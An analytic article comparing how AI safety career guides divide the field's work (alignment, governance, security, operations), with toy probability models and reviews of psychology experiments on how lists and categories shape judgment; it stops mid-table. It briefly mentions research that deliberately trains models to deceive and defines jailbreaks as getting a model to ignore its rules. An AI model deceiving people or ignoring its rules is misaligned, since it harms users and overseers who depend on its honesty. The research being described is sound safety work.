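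The choice of path also depends on how soon AI advances and how far along someone is in their career. Todd described three scenarios: AI matches people at most mental work by about 2030, it does so somewhat later, or progress stalls for decades. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd therefore thought that younger people should generally plan for the slower scenarios, while established professionals could concentrate on the fastest one.

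Todd was optimistic about the shortage of operations staff, because anyone who had worked in business might already have the skills. An 80,000 Hours review from August 2026 described the senior jobs as more demanding. It covers chief operating officers, who build the systems that carry out an organisation's strategy; chiefs of staff, who take over some of a leader's work; recruiting leads; and managers of programmes or research. Employers in two surveys had named senior management and operations as their hardest positions to fill. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. Some donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years.

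Experienced managers still get turned down, often because they haven't shown that they understand AI safety or the organisation's priorities. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could stand in for the leaders, for instance by drawing up a budget on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon. Narrower jobs, such as setting up personnel or computer systems, usually require less of this understanding. The requirement also varies by employer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed view of what could go wrong and how to prevent it, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has less of a house view.

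Wiblin called similar jobs "complementary" in 2017. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was describing the senior ones as positions that can multiply a whole team's output and that require strategic judgement about AI. According to the review, applicants don't have to put alignment first, but they should understand what their employer is trying to achieve.

For people who can't change careers, Todd suggested donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI and building political support for a possible pause. In November, *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) proposed seven projects for the same audience. Wiblin wrote that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want developers to be more careful, but don't yet care enough about the issue to move politicians. He thought US officials would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence if the issue became their government's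 top priority.

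## How other guides divide the same work

Other advisers recommend much the same jobs to newcomers as 80,000 Hours does but group them differently. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy (the foundation now called Coefficient Giving), listed eight groups of jobs in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an early 2023 article on his blog Cold Takes. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, offers three career paths. In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, Peter Slattery divided the people working on AI safety into four groups. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, also from 2022, covers only alignment roles.

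Two more schemes sort things other than jobs. AISafety.com, a directory of courses, vacancies and funders, maps more than 200 organisations and projects by type. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published *What is AI alignment?*, in which staff member Adam Jones (2024) split the problem itself into five parts.

| Guide | Categories | First category | Where alignment sits | Security separate? | Operations separate? |
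|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery, 2022 | 4 groups of people | Strategy | Inside "technical" | No | No |
| Rogers-Smith, 2022 | 6 technical roles | Theoretical research lead | It is the whole subject | No, but named as an alternative | No, but support roles named as an alternative |
| Cold Takes, 2023 | 8 groups of jobs | Research and engineering | In the first group | Yes | No |
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | 5 parts of the problem | Alignment | One of the five | No | No |
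| AISafety.info | 3 career paths | Alignment research | It is the first path | No, under field-building | No, under two of the paths |
| AISafety.com's map, 2026 | More than a dozen types of organisation or resource | Advocacy (alphabetical order) | Split between conceptual and empirical research | No | No |

Only Karnofsky has a separate category for security, and none of the six guides has one for operations. 80,000 Hours listed both as separate roles in its 2025 profile.

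The guides also refer to and draw on one another. AISafety.info sends readers to the 80,000 Hours reviews of technical safety and governance. Karnofsky named 80,000 Hours as a starting point for individual advice, Rogers-Smith recommended speaking to its advisers, and 80,000 Hours drew on Rogers-Smith's guide. Many guides separate technical work from governance, but their writers may not have arrived at that division independently.

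### Guides for choosing a job

Karnofsky's table sorts jobs into eight groups and lists what an applicant would need for each. Research takes technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI. Forecasting takes a strong track record, and people can do it part-time. Four of the groups suit generalists. Advising governments and working on political campaigns are separate groups, although most other guides would put both under governance.

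Before he gets to jobs, Karnofsky lists four things that could reduce the risks: alignment research, standards that dangerous AI projects would have to meet, careful AI companies that stay among the leaders, and strong security. His list of jobs doesn't match this list. He thought developing standards could have a huge impact, but in 2023 he put it near the end of the article, among "low-guidance" options, because the work had barely begun, there were few openings, and a newcomer was unlikely to find a mentor. By March 2026, AISafety.com's map included the AI Standards Lab, which drafts text for safety standards, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that helps lead their development.

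Karnofsky thought security was important and short of people. Someone who stole a powerful model could use it without the owner's precautions, which would make almost every other risk worse. AI companies had trouble finding good security staff, and newcomers could learn from a large profession outside AI. He found it plausible that one more good person would help as much in security as in alignment, which is a reason to doubt the priority view.

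AISafety.info has only three paths: alignment research, governance and field-building. It suggests field-building to people who don't find either of the others appealing or suited to their skills, so that path has to cover all the remaining work, including grantmaking, communications, founding new projects, information security and expertise in AI hardware. The label is misleading, because protecting models from theft doesn't bring people into the field. Operations appears under both alignment research and field-building. The categories are crude, but AISafety.info uses them mainly to direct people to other resources. Every path links to free advice calls, and the research and governance paths also link to a long review.

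Of the guides that cover the whole field, AISafety.info makes alignment the most central. It says the technical problem should be solved first, and that global cooperation is then needed to apply the solutions carefully. It also calls for governance to keep AI development tightly controlled and cautiously paced, so it doesn't endorse the sufficiency view. But it advises people pursuing governance or field-building to study the alignment problem in particular, so that they don't take a job that seems to improve safety but speeds up AI.

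Rogers-Smith's guide is much narrower, as its title makes clear. Near the start, he names nine other ways to reduce the risks, including strategy, governance, security, support roles and grantmaking. He thinks great work in one of these is probably better than mediocre alignment work, because a small share of people have most of the impact. Then he turns to six technical roles, taking most of the descriptions from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah:

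- theoretical research lead
- theoretical research contributor
- empirical research lead
- empirical research contributor
- professor
- software engineer

Leads choose research projects and contributors carry them out. Theorists mostly think and write, while empirical researchers run experiments on AI models. Rogers-Smith considers the choice between theory and experiment the main decision for someone entering the field. He advises choosing by personal fit because researchers disagree so much about which work is most valuable. Some of the roles hardly existed in May 2022, when, as far as he knew, only the Alignment Research Center hired theoretical contributors.

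In its technical review, 80,000 Hours reused the terms "research lead" and "research contributor", which Rogers-Smith had written for alignment, and applied them to technical safety as a whole. The change made little difference to practical advice, since a software engineer needs many of the same skills to build a test for dangerous capabilities as to run an alignment experiment. But readers of the two guides could prepare for the same job and learn different names for it.

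People who run job boards face a harder problem than guide writers, who can mention a doubtful case in a note. They have to decide whether to list each vacancy, and readers may never learn about a job that is left out. *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, written by the maker of one board, counts safety researchers, governance researchers and engineers who evaluate models as clearly in scope. It describes model security, compliance, and trust and safety (the work of stopping abuse on a company's products) as "much more borderline" and asks for advice on how to handle them.

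### Maps of the people and organisations

Slattery was planning a series of posts on building the AI safety movement, not trying to help anyone choose a career. People who commented on a draft had used terms such as "field-building", "community building" and "buying time". He couldn't tell where these overlapped, so he first tried to describe who was already in the community. He wrote as a non-expert and asked for corrections.

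Slattery's four overlapping groups were strategy, governance, technical and movement building. They ask different questions, so one subject can concern all of them. His example was interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model. Technical researchers ask how to make models easier to interpret. People in governance ask what the best policy on interpretability would be in a particular setting, and strategists ask how to divide the money for it. Movement builders ask what the community needs to do the research better.

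Slattery also compared the groups to parts of a government. Strategy was the executive branch, governance the foreign ministry, the technical group a cybersecurity agency, and movement building the personnel office. One commenter asked whether people in governance should therefore defer to the strategists. Slattery thought "deferring" was too strong, but suspected that many people in governance would welcome strategic advice.

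Another commenter saw no reason to separate strategy from governance, since people in governance already thought about the overall strategy. The commenter worried about specialists who would communicate only through published reports, and preferred to divide AI safety into governance, alignment and field-building. Slattery replied that this was fine and perhaps correct. He said the post described how things were, not how they should be, and that many people belonged to more than one group. He still found it useful to keep strategy separate, because a lot of current strategy work didn't fit any of the commenter's three categories, such as forecasts that use biology as a guide to how fast AI will progress.

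The commenter also replaced Slattery's "technical" with "alignment", and neither of them mentioned the change. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon would belong in Slattery's technical group, but on the commenter's list they would either count as an alignment researcher or have no obvious place.

AISafety.com's map, last updated in March 2026, gives a better picture of the community today. It has separate categories for governance, strategy, advocacy, forecasting, funding, blogs and podcasts, but none called "alignment". An organisation can appear in several categories. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is under empirical research, conceptual research and advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the map describes as the original technical safety organisation, is now under governance and advocacy as well as conceptual research, because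 it has turned to policy and public outreach. A list of career paths can't record a change like that, because the paths stay the same when an employer moves from one to another.

The map also has a career support category. It includes Probably Good, which helps people who want a meaningful impact compare careers and plan their next steps, and Heron, which connects security professionals with jobs protecting AI. The map has no separate security category for Heron.

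AISafety.com divides the work more simply for visitors who want a job. Around the end of 2025, its home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, advertised positions in "research, policy, operations, and more", although the map has no category for operations. Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains both AISafety.com and AISafety.info, so the difference between three paths and more than a dozen categories probably reflects the purpose of each page more than any disagreement about the field.

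### BlueDot's five parts of the problem

Jones starts by asking what has to happen for AI to go well. He defines alignment much as Christiano does. Capabilities work makes systems better at what they are trying to do. Moral philosophy is about what people should intend, and governance deters harmful development and use. Resilience prepares the rest of society for damage that still occurs, for instance by fixing software before attackers can exploit it. Jones compares alignment to having the tools to steer, moral philosophy to knowing where to go, and governance to making sure people steer there.

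Jones states the one-branch view directly when he calls alignment and capabilities together "likely necessary, but insufficient" for a good outcome. His article also shows why a list of necessary things makes a poor list of careers. In a footnote, he advises people who want to do the most good not to work on capabilities, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do so and faster progress could be dangerous while other safety work lags behind. Operations and field-building aren't on his list, presumably because an office manager or recruiter can help with any of the five parts.

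Jones warns readers that the categories aren't tidy and that some problems fall under several of them. One example is jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its rules. They are an alignment problem because the model fails to do what its makers intended. They are also a governance problem if nothing deters the person misusing the model, and a resilience problem if society can't limit the harm. A student who learns about jailbreaks in an alignment course might never consider the governance and resilience problems.

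BlueDot's own teaching has divided the work more simply. Jones wrote the article for a course on alignment. BlueDot reissued Rogers-Smith's 2022 careers guide with minor updates by Jones, and recommended its alignment course to readers who didn't yet know the arguments. AISafety.com's home page later described BlueDot's introductory course as having two tracks, technical and governance, with no separate track for moral philosophy or resilience.

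In early 2025 Jones argued the point more forcefully in *Alignment is not all you need*. He thought that the usual division of AI risk into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment hid three problems that would remain after researchers solved alignment:

- **Coordination.** Companies and countries racing to be first might not apply the solution properly, and a careful developer that slowed down could lose its lead to a careless one.
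- **Power.** Whoever first controlled AI that could replace most human workers might gain lasting military, economic and political dominance.
- **Economics.** As with gradual disempowerment, people whose labour nobody needed would lose their leverage. Jones compared this to countries that live off natural resources, which tend to have poor institutions and high inequality. A universal basic income wouldn't solve the problem unless the people in charge had a reason to keep paying it, and it might not reach people in countries without AI companies.

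None of these is a category of job, since someone could work on any of them as an economist, a diplomat or a campaigner, or from inside an AI company. A newcomer would learn from Jones that alignment isn't enough, but would still need a guide like Karnofsky's to find out where to apply.

### When "alignment" means all technical work

Several advisers use "alignment" for the whole technical side of the field. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, divided *AGI safety career advice* into general mindset, alignment research and governance work. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* gives "technical alignment research and governance" as the two main paths to impact, though it warns that both are becoming more competitive and that the field may be shorter of people elsewhere. Using "alignment" this way is reasonable shorthand for experienced readers, but a newcomer could conclude that technical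 people work only on what AI systems are trying to do.

Karnofsky objected to this use of the word and gave two examples of research that people tended to lump in with alignment. The first was threat assessment, or finding out how dangerous AI systems might become. A researcher might deliberately train a model to deceive people in order to learn what produces the behaviour and whether existing safety methods can stop it, much as medical researchers give mice cancer to study the disease. The results could persuade governments to be more careful, or show that the danger is small. The second was research to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse to help build a biological weapon. Karnofsky thought both areas received at least slightly too little investment, even compared with alignment.

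He wasn't entirely consistent. His summary table has a row for research and engineering on "AI safety", but the section on those jobs begins by saying the reader can contribute to "alignment research", which is the broad use of the term he was arguing against, and only later makes the distinction.

AISafety.info uses "alignment" even more loosely in *How can I build a career in AI alignment?*, which covers coordination to avoid catastrophe, advocacy and operations as well as theory and engineering. Yet the site's *What is AI alignment?* informally defines alignment as making an AI's goals line up with some target set of values, such as its creators'. That definition probably excludes campaigning for an international treaty, which the careers page would count as alignment work. *AI's goals may not match ours*, also on the site, acknowledges "some ambiguity in the term" and notes that people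 discussing today's systems often mean control over visible behaviour, such as whether a chatbot will use ethnic slurs.

The broad meaning of "alignment" makes it hard to tell what newcomers believe. If the word includes treaties, advocacy and operations, "alignment is what matters" means little more than "AI safety is what matters". Under the narrow meaning, the same words could express the sufficiency view. In *AI alignment* (2023), the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that people often use "alignment" interchangeably with "AI safety", or as the name for the solution to AI risk. He called this misleading because aligned AI would still pose terrible risks.

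The comments on Jones's 2025 post include a clear case of the confusion. One reader saw little risk that a company with a working alignment solution would fail to use it, since its own people would die if it didn't. The reader also thought the economic problem would disappear, because an AI aligned with human values would use the world's resources for everyone's benefit. Jones replied that by "aligned" he meant systems that try to do what their creators intend. Such a system could work well for its creators and still be bad for the world. The reader agreed, and admitted to having used two meanings of "alignment" without noticing. The reader now thought that, under Jones's definition, whoever won the race to build advanced AI would control the economy, and everyone else would depend on that group choosing to act in humanity's interest.

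## Arguments for and against separating technical and governance careers

Most guides separate technical work from governance, however they divide the remaining work. Research agendas made a similar division first, but to sort questions to study rather than jobs for newcomers.

### Where the division came from

Luke Muehlhauser's early guide, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012), divides the work into meta-work (gathering money, skills and people), strategy work (finding out which actions would help) and direct work (taking those actions). It counts both technical research and political action as direct work. *AI the problem with solutions*, from the same period, is closer to the later division between technical and governance work. It separates technical research problems from strategic ones, such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race.

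Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted short-term research into economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Their paper drew on a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Under computer science they listed four problems:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements
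- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them doesn't still behave badly
- security against manipulation by outsiders
- human control of a system once it is running

The long-term section, which covers superintelligence, keeps these four headings and drops economics and law, though the paper says all its lists are only examples. Some questions already involve both governance and technical work. For example, lawyers would have to define "meaningful human control" over a weapon, and engineers would have to make sure people kept it.

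*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes technical from strategic safety work. Technical work makes AI systems more predictable, transparent and aligned, while strategic work studies how society can prepare for them, including through research on international politics and arms races. Cotton-Barratt wanted to know which kinds of work most needed money and people, and he considered that comparison strategic work too. His colleague Max Dalton had built a mathematical model of how extra funding turns into progress. Technical projects fitted the model best because their results were easier to observe. A ranking based on such a model could therefore undervalue strategic work because its effects are hard to measure.

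Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, made the sharpest division. AI safety was about how people build AI, and AI governance was about the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. In a footnote, Dafoe wrote that the two could serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI. Operations and field-building could arguably count as governance under this division, because Dafoe defined governance very broadly. The definition included giving the people who build AI the training, resources and "organizational home" they need.

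Technical work also had a head start. In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe said AI strategy was about two years behind AI safety. He thought this was probably because AI researchers noticed the problem first, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology. Early guides may have put technical research first partly for the same reason.

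### The case for separate tracks

Newcomers can't prepare for everything at once. Dafoe warned that getting up to speed in AI governance alone could take several months. He was willing to tell an individual what to prioritise, but he saw a vast range of work for researchers as a group and wanted them to specialise according to their comparative advantage, interests and insight. On the podcast he suggested that newcomers also ask which community of scholars and policymakers they would be most comfortable in. A law student and a programmer would probably answer differently, even if they agreed about the risks.

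The ways into the two fields differ too. Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) recommended that people who wanted to carry out AI policy study politics, international relations, quantitative social science or law. They should then look for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act once researchers had worked out which policies to support. This is poor advice for someone who wants to run experiments on AI models. Flynn was the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute and had seen how hard it was to find people for strategy research, where the only good sign of ability was past success in it.

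A commenter with experience of the medical establishment doubted that clever outsiders could do governance research by theorising. If ten of them proposed hypotheses about medicine, the commenter wrote, someone who had worked in it for years could refute those hypotheses in minutes. If governments and companies are as hard to understand from the outside, governance work takes years of experience that a technical researcher can't gain while doing technical work.

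A short list is also easier to use. Flynn's post ran to 3,600 words, with endnotes on disagreements among its reviewers. One commenter summarized it as three options: do strategy research, support it through operations, or get into a position to influence policy and wait. Another reader had taken away the same thing. Flynn had written that there were "lots of ways to slice this space" and invited readers to discard the post's terms afterwards, but a newcomer can act on three options more easily than on that caveat.

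These are good reasons to give the two groups different reading lists and first jobs, but weaker reasons to keep them apart later, when an engineer may need to know what a regulator can enforce.

### Work that needs both skills

A treaty limiting the training of large AI models would need a way to check that countries were complying. Diplomats could negotiate the limit, but engineers would have to find ways to verify where chips were and what they were computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) includes both verification problems in a long catalogue of technical work that supports governance.

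"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" describes three ways technical work can help governance. It can identify a need for action, for instance when progress in video generation suggests that convincing fakes are coming. It can inform a choice between policies whose effectiveness depends on technical details. It can also make a policy enforceable, for example by giving outside auditors reliable ways to test a model without access to its inner workings. A table matches the problems to readers' backgrounds, including machine learning, cryptography, hardware engineering and statistics, but not law or politics. An engineer who skips the governance section of a career guide could therefore miss a field that needs engineers.

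A defender of separate tracks can reply that this work still belongs on one side. Reuel and colleagues put it under governance because it doesn't aim directly to make AI systems safer. They include safety methods only where these support governance. One of their examples is a model that resists malicious modification. A developer might build one to make a product safer, and a regulator might want to require it before release. The engineering could be the same in both cases, so a rule based on purpose can classify the project without helping a student decide what to learn.

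A better reply is that a project can need both skills even if no single member has both. The treaty needs diplomats and engineers who can understand each other, but most of them could still train in separate fields. Guides can also list the combined work as its own path, as 80,000 Hours now does with technical governance. I would not make that path the model for everyone, though, because Reuel and colleagues warn that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance. For example, countries affected by AI would still need a say in international decisions about it, and that depends mostly on politics.

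### Jobs that fit neither track

Security has moved between categories more than any other subject. Russell and colleagues put it under computer science, while Reuel and colleagues treat it as one of six capacities that governance needs. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists information security as one of four kinds of intervention, but he thought people working to reduce existential risks gave it little emphasis. If he was right, one reason could be that technical researchers and policy specialists each thought security was someone else's job.

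Operations has a similar problem. Flynn's institute needed to fill four operations jobs within a few months, and other organisations were also short of operations staff. Flynn thought these shortages made it harder to build research groups, and so delayed the strategy research that policy work depended on. An administrator could therefore speed up both governance and alignment without working directly on policy or models.

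Career guides usually put work that is neither technical nor governance in a third category. This works reasonably well for operations, because an accountant can apply to a laboratory or a think tank with much the same skills. Security specialists need more specific advice, and they might not notice a heading such as "other roles". Muehlhauser's 2012 division handled support work better, since one of its three main groups was gathering money and people. But it would have given lawyers and programmers very little guidance on where to apply.

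### Whether governance looks like an extra

Separate tracks can also make AI safety look like a technical problem with some social questions attached. Krueger (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that it isn't purely technical. Keeping a person involved in an AI system's decisions may become very expensive, and a developer who pays for safety shares the benefit with everyone else. Developers will therefore tend to spend too little on safety, even if researchers know what to do.

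Some researchers want to bring social questions into technical work. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment, which makes the question of whose goals an AI system serves part of alignment. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* suggests ways for existing safety research to take account of social context. This could help researchers notice harms they would otherwise miss. But it could also reinforce the impression it is meant to correct, that social questions are separate from technical work, because it starts with existing research and adds social context to it.

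One argument for a separate governance track is that it gives social questions their own experts and employers. Which field seems central also depends on who is classifying the work. Dafoe divided governance research into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and made AI safety one part of the first. He compared the three to building a city, which requires people who know the strength of steel, people who deal with the competing interests of residents and businesses, and people who draw up a plan. In that comparison, technical work is like steel, which tall buildings need but few people would call the main part of a city.

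### Ranked first and still not enough

An example with invented numbers can test whether a top-ranked kind of work must be the main part of the solution. Suppose AI goes well only if alignment and governance both succeed, and that alignment has a 0.3 chance of success (*a*) and governance a 0.6 chance (*g*). The chance of a good outcome is then *a* × *g*, or 0.18.

| One person's contribution | Chance of a good outcome | Gain |
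|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.01 to alignment | 0.31 × 0.60 = 0.186 | 0.006 |
| Adds 0.01 to governance | 0.30 × 0.61 = 0.183 | 0.003 |
| Adds 0.03 to governance | 0.30 × 0.63 = 0.189 | 0.009 |

If a person can add the same amount to either alignment or governance, alignment should rank first because the gain is twice as large. But governance may be less crowded, so a person who could add 0.01 to alignment could add 0.03 to governance, which would then rank first. If they could add only 0.02 to governance, the two would tie, since 0.02 × 0.3 equals 0.01 × 0.6. Real contributions would be far smaller, but dividing them all by a thousand would not change the order.

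Both kinds of work are necessary, because if the chance of success in either fell to zero, so would the chance of a good outcome. Alignment ranks first in the equal comparison only because its chance of success is lower, at 0.3 compared with 0.6 for governance. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the order. Perfect alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.6, while perfect governance would raise it only to 0.3. One could reasonably call alignment the bigger problem here, but solving it would still leave a 40% chance of failure.

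The calculation assumes that the two chances are independent and that the only route to success needs both. A plan with many necessary steps can easily fail. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. Having alternative routes makes a plan more likely to succeed, and Karnofsky thought that any of the four interventions could improve the odds.

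Suppose instead that either success would be enough. Good alignment might make AI safe even with poor institutions, or strong institutions might keep everyone from building unsafe AI. With the same starting numbers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4), or 0.72. Adding 0.01 to alignment now gains 0.004, while adding 0.01 to governance gains 0.007. So alignment ranks first only in the version where it wouldn't be enough on its own. A reader can't tell from the ranking alone which version the author believes.

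The truth may lie between these two views. In the Arbital essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Paul Christiano argued that progress was needed on both fronts but that strength on one could make up for weakness on the other. The important question was how much less efficient safe AI would be than unsafe AI. Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could cope with a 10% gap, perhaps through informal cooperation among researchers or modest regulation. With a tenfold gap, the temptation to use unsafe systems would probably be too strong. If safe AI were just as efficient as unsafe AI, Christiano thought the most serious concerns would be resolved however badly society coordinated. This is close to the sufficiency view, although Christiano defines safe AI as leaving users in control of what their systems gain, whether or not they use it well.

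Nobody knows how far success in technical safety could make up for a lack of success in governance, or vice versa. Cotton-Barratt (2017) recommended spreading effort across strategies suited to different AI scenarios. This would also limit the damage if a ranking were based on the wrong model.

### When governance buys time for alignment

The two chances are probably not independent either. A rule or treaty that slows AI development would give alignment researchers more time, so governance work could raise both chances. In the first version of the example, suppose that adding 0.01 to governance also adds 0.005 to alignment. The chance of a good outcome becomes 0.305 × 0.61, or about 0.186. Governance work then does as well as alignment work even if it is no less crowded, and it would rank first if it added more than 0.005 to alignment.

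How much time governance could add for safety work depends on who cooperates. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagines about ten years under strong international cooperation, and one to three years if only the US government secures a lead. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more openness from AI laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power could also help with dangers that remain after researchers solve alignment, so the proposal's benefits don't depend entirely on how researchers use the extra years.

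*Ways to buy time* argues that more alignment researchers should work on buying time instead of technical research. A researcher who follows this advice because they think alignment is the most important problem could end up in a job that most guides would list under governance or advocacy.

Extra time is worth less if researchers can't use it, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists as a possible objection to delay. Safety work may go best just before people build the dangerous systems, when researchers can study similar ones, so a pause at that point might help much more than an equally long one years earlier. Alignment research can also make governance easier, as Christiano's argument implies, because companies have less reason to resist a safety rule if safe systems cost them little.

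Dafoe called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the major risks, including misaligned AI, which sounds like the sufficiency view in reverse. His claim relied on the link between governance and alignment, since he expected misalignment to be much more likely if companies and countries were racing, because safety measures take time and money. On this view, good institutions would be nearly enough partly because they would let technical researchers finish their work, which would still be needed.

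A guide can therefore rank alignment first and, without contradicting itself, say that AI won't go well without governance. But readers who see only the ranking could easily conclude that solving alignment would be enough, because the ranking doesn't rule that out. The guide would need to explain what could still go wrong after researchers had solved alignment.

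## Experiments on how lists and categories shape judgment

Newcomers often learn about AI risk work from someone else's list. Psychologists have tested in controlled experiments how lists affect judgment, though the participants were thinking about cars, weather, job applicants and donations. People tend to forget what a list leaves out and to spread their judgments too evenly over what it contains. These two habits can lead readers of career guides to make opposite mistakes.

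### Forgetting what is missing

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh labeled "all other problems". Two groups of students saw a shortened tree with only three of the named branches and "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

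Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Missing share that reached "other" |
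|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with the students' 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part across both versions of the tree, so the difference could be partly chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still didn't adjust enough.

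In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought the overall chance that a car would fail to start was lower. A reader who sees only some of the dangers from AI might likewise underestimate the total danger and misjudge which part is largest.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people more easily think of causes they have just read about. The second is ambiguity, since someone might count a fault from a missing branch under a branch that is still there. The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust would often be reasonable in a career guide. If an adviser who knows the field never mentions accountants, a newcomer has some reason to think that accountants matter less.

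### Spreading weight too evenly

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the probabilities people give depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every category an equal probability, such as one half for two categories or one seventh for seven, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully explain the effect.

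The wording of a question alone can change how people divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no, while "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged an applicant's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the applicants.

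Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They again found partition dependence in most of the probability judgments, including those about the job applicant, but the effects were weaker. In the original study of decisions, 23% of participants chose a risky option when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested many. This result did not replicate consistently, so the evidence that categories affect decisions is weaker than the evidence that they affect probability judgments.

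People also spread money and choices too evenly. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) shows this in six studies in which people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over time, or chose items from a menu. Grouping the options differently changed their allocations and choices. The effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences.

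Leonardo Cohen questioned some details of these studies when he reviewed a plan to repeat three of them for Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022). In one task, people had to divide 100% of a donation between national and international funds, then divide 100% among the national funds alone. Cohen thought most people wouldn't realise that the second 100% was only part of the first. He also doubted that the number of bottles of wine someone had drunk was a good measure of expertise.

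According to Ding and Feldman, the replication still succeeded, although another team found no effect when it repeated a related experiment on choosing sweets from bowls. Ding and Feldman also cite a hiring study in which experienced human resources staff showed the bias, choosing applicants who varied more on whichever trait was used to group them, such as gender, nationality or university.

### More space, more headings and first place

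Newspapers offer a rough test of whether people give more weight to whatever gets more coverage. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They compared the estimates with coverage in two local newspapers, one on each coast, sampled in alternate months over a year. The papers printed 528 articles on homicide and one on stomach cancer. Participants thought homicide killed more people, but by the official figures stomach cancer killed about five times as many.

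The correlation between people's estimates for all the causes of death and the number of deaths reported in the newspapers was about 0.70. It was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other after an adjustment for how common each cause really was. This doesn't prove that coverage changed people's estimates, because editors may print more about what readers already fear. If coverage did have an effect, readers of the career profiles might favour the subject that got the most space, which was technical work in the 2025 profile and policy in the 2017 profile.

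The fault-tree experiments suggest that headings matter more than length. In the original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), adding detail to some or all of the branches made only a small difference, but presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. By that logic, 80,000 Hours raised the standing of governance more by splitting the path into three than it could have by writing a longer section under the old heading.

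Partition dependence can't explain an advantage for the first item on a list, because it pulls people toward giving every category an equal share, whatever the order. If it were the only influence on readers, moving governance above technical research, as 80,000 Hours did in August 2024, would have had no effect on them. But position could still matter to people who stop reading early, because they see only part of the list. In the 2025 profile, someone who stopped partway through the main text might have read only about technical work, while someone who skipped to the closing list of jobs would have seen governance first.

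### Opposite predictions for career guides

The two habits lead to different predictions about the same guide. Readers who knew nothing and treated every category equally would give the shares below.

| What the reader sees | Share for technical or alignment work | What the reader may forget |
|---|---|---|
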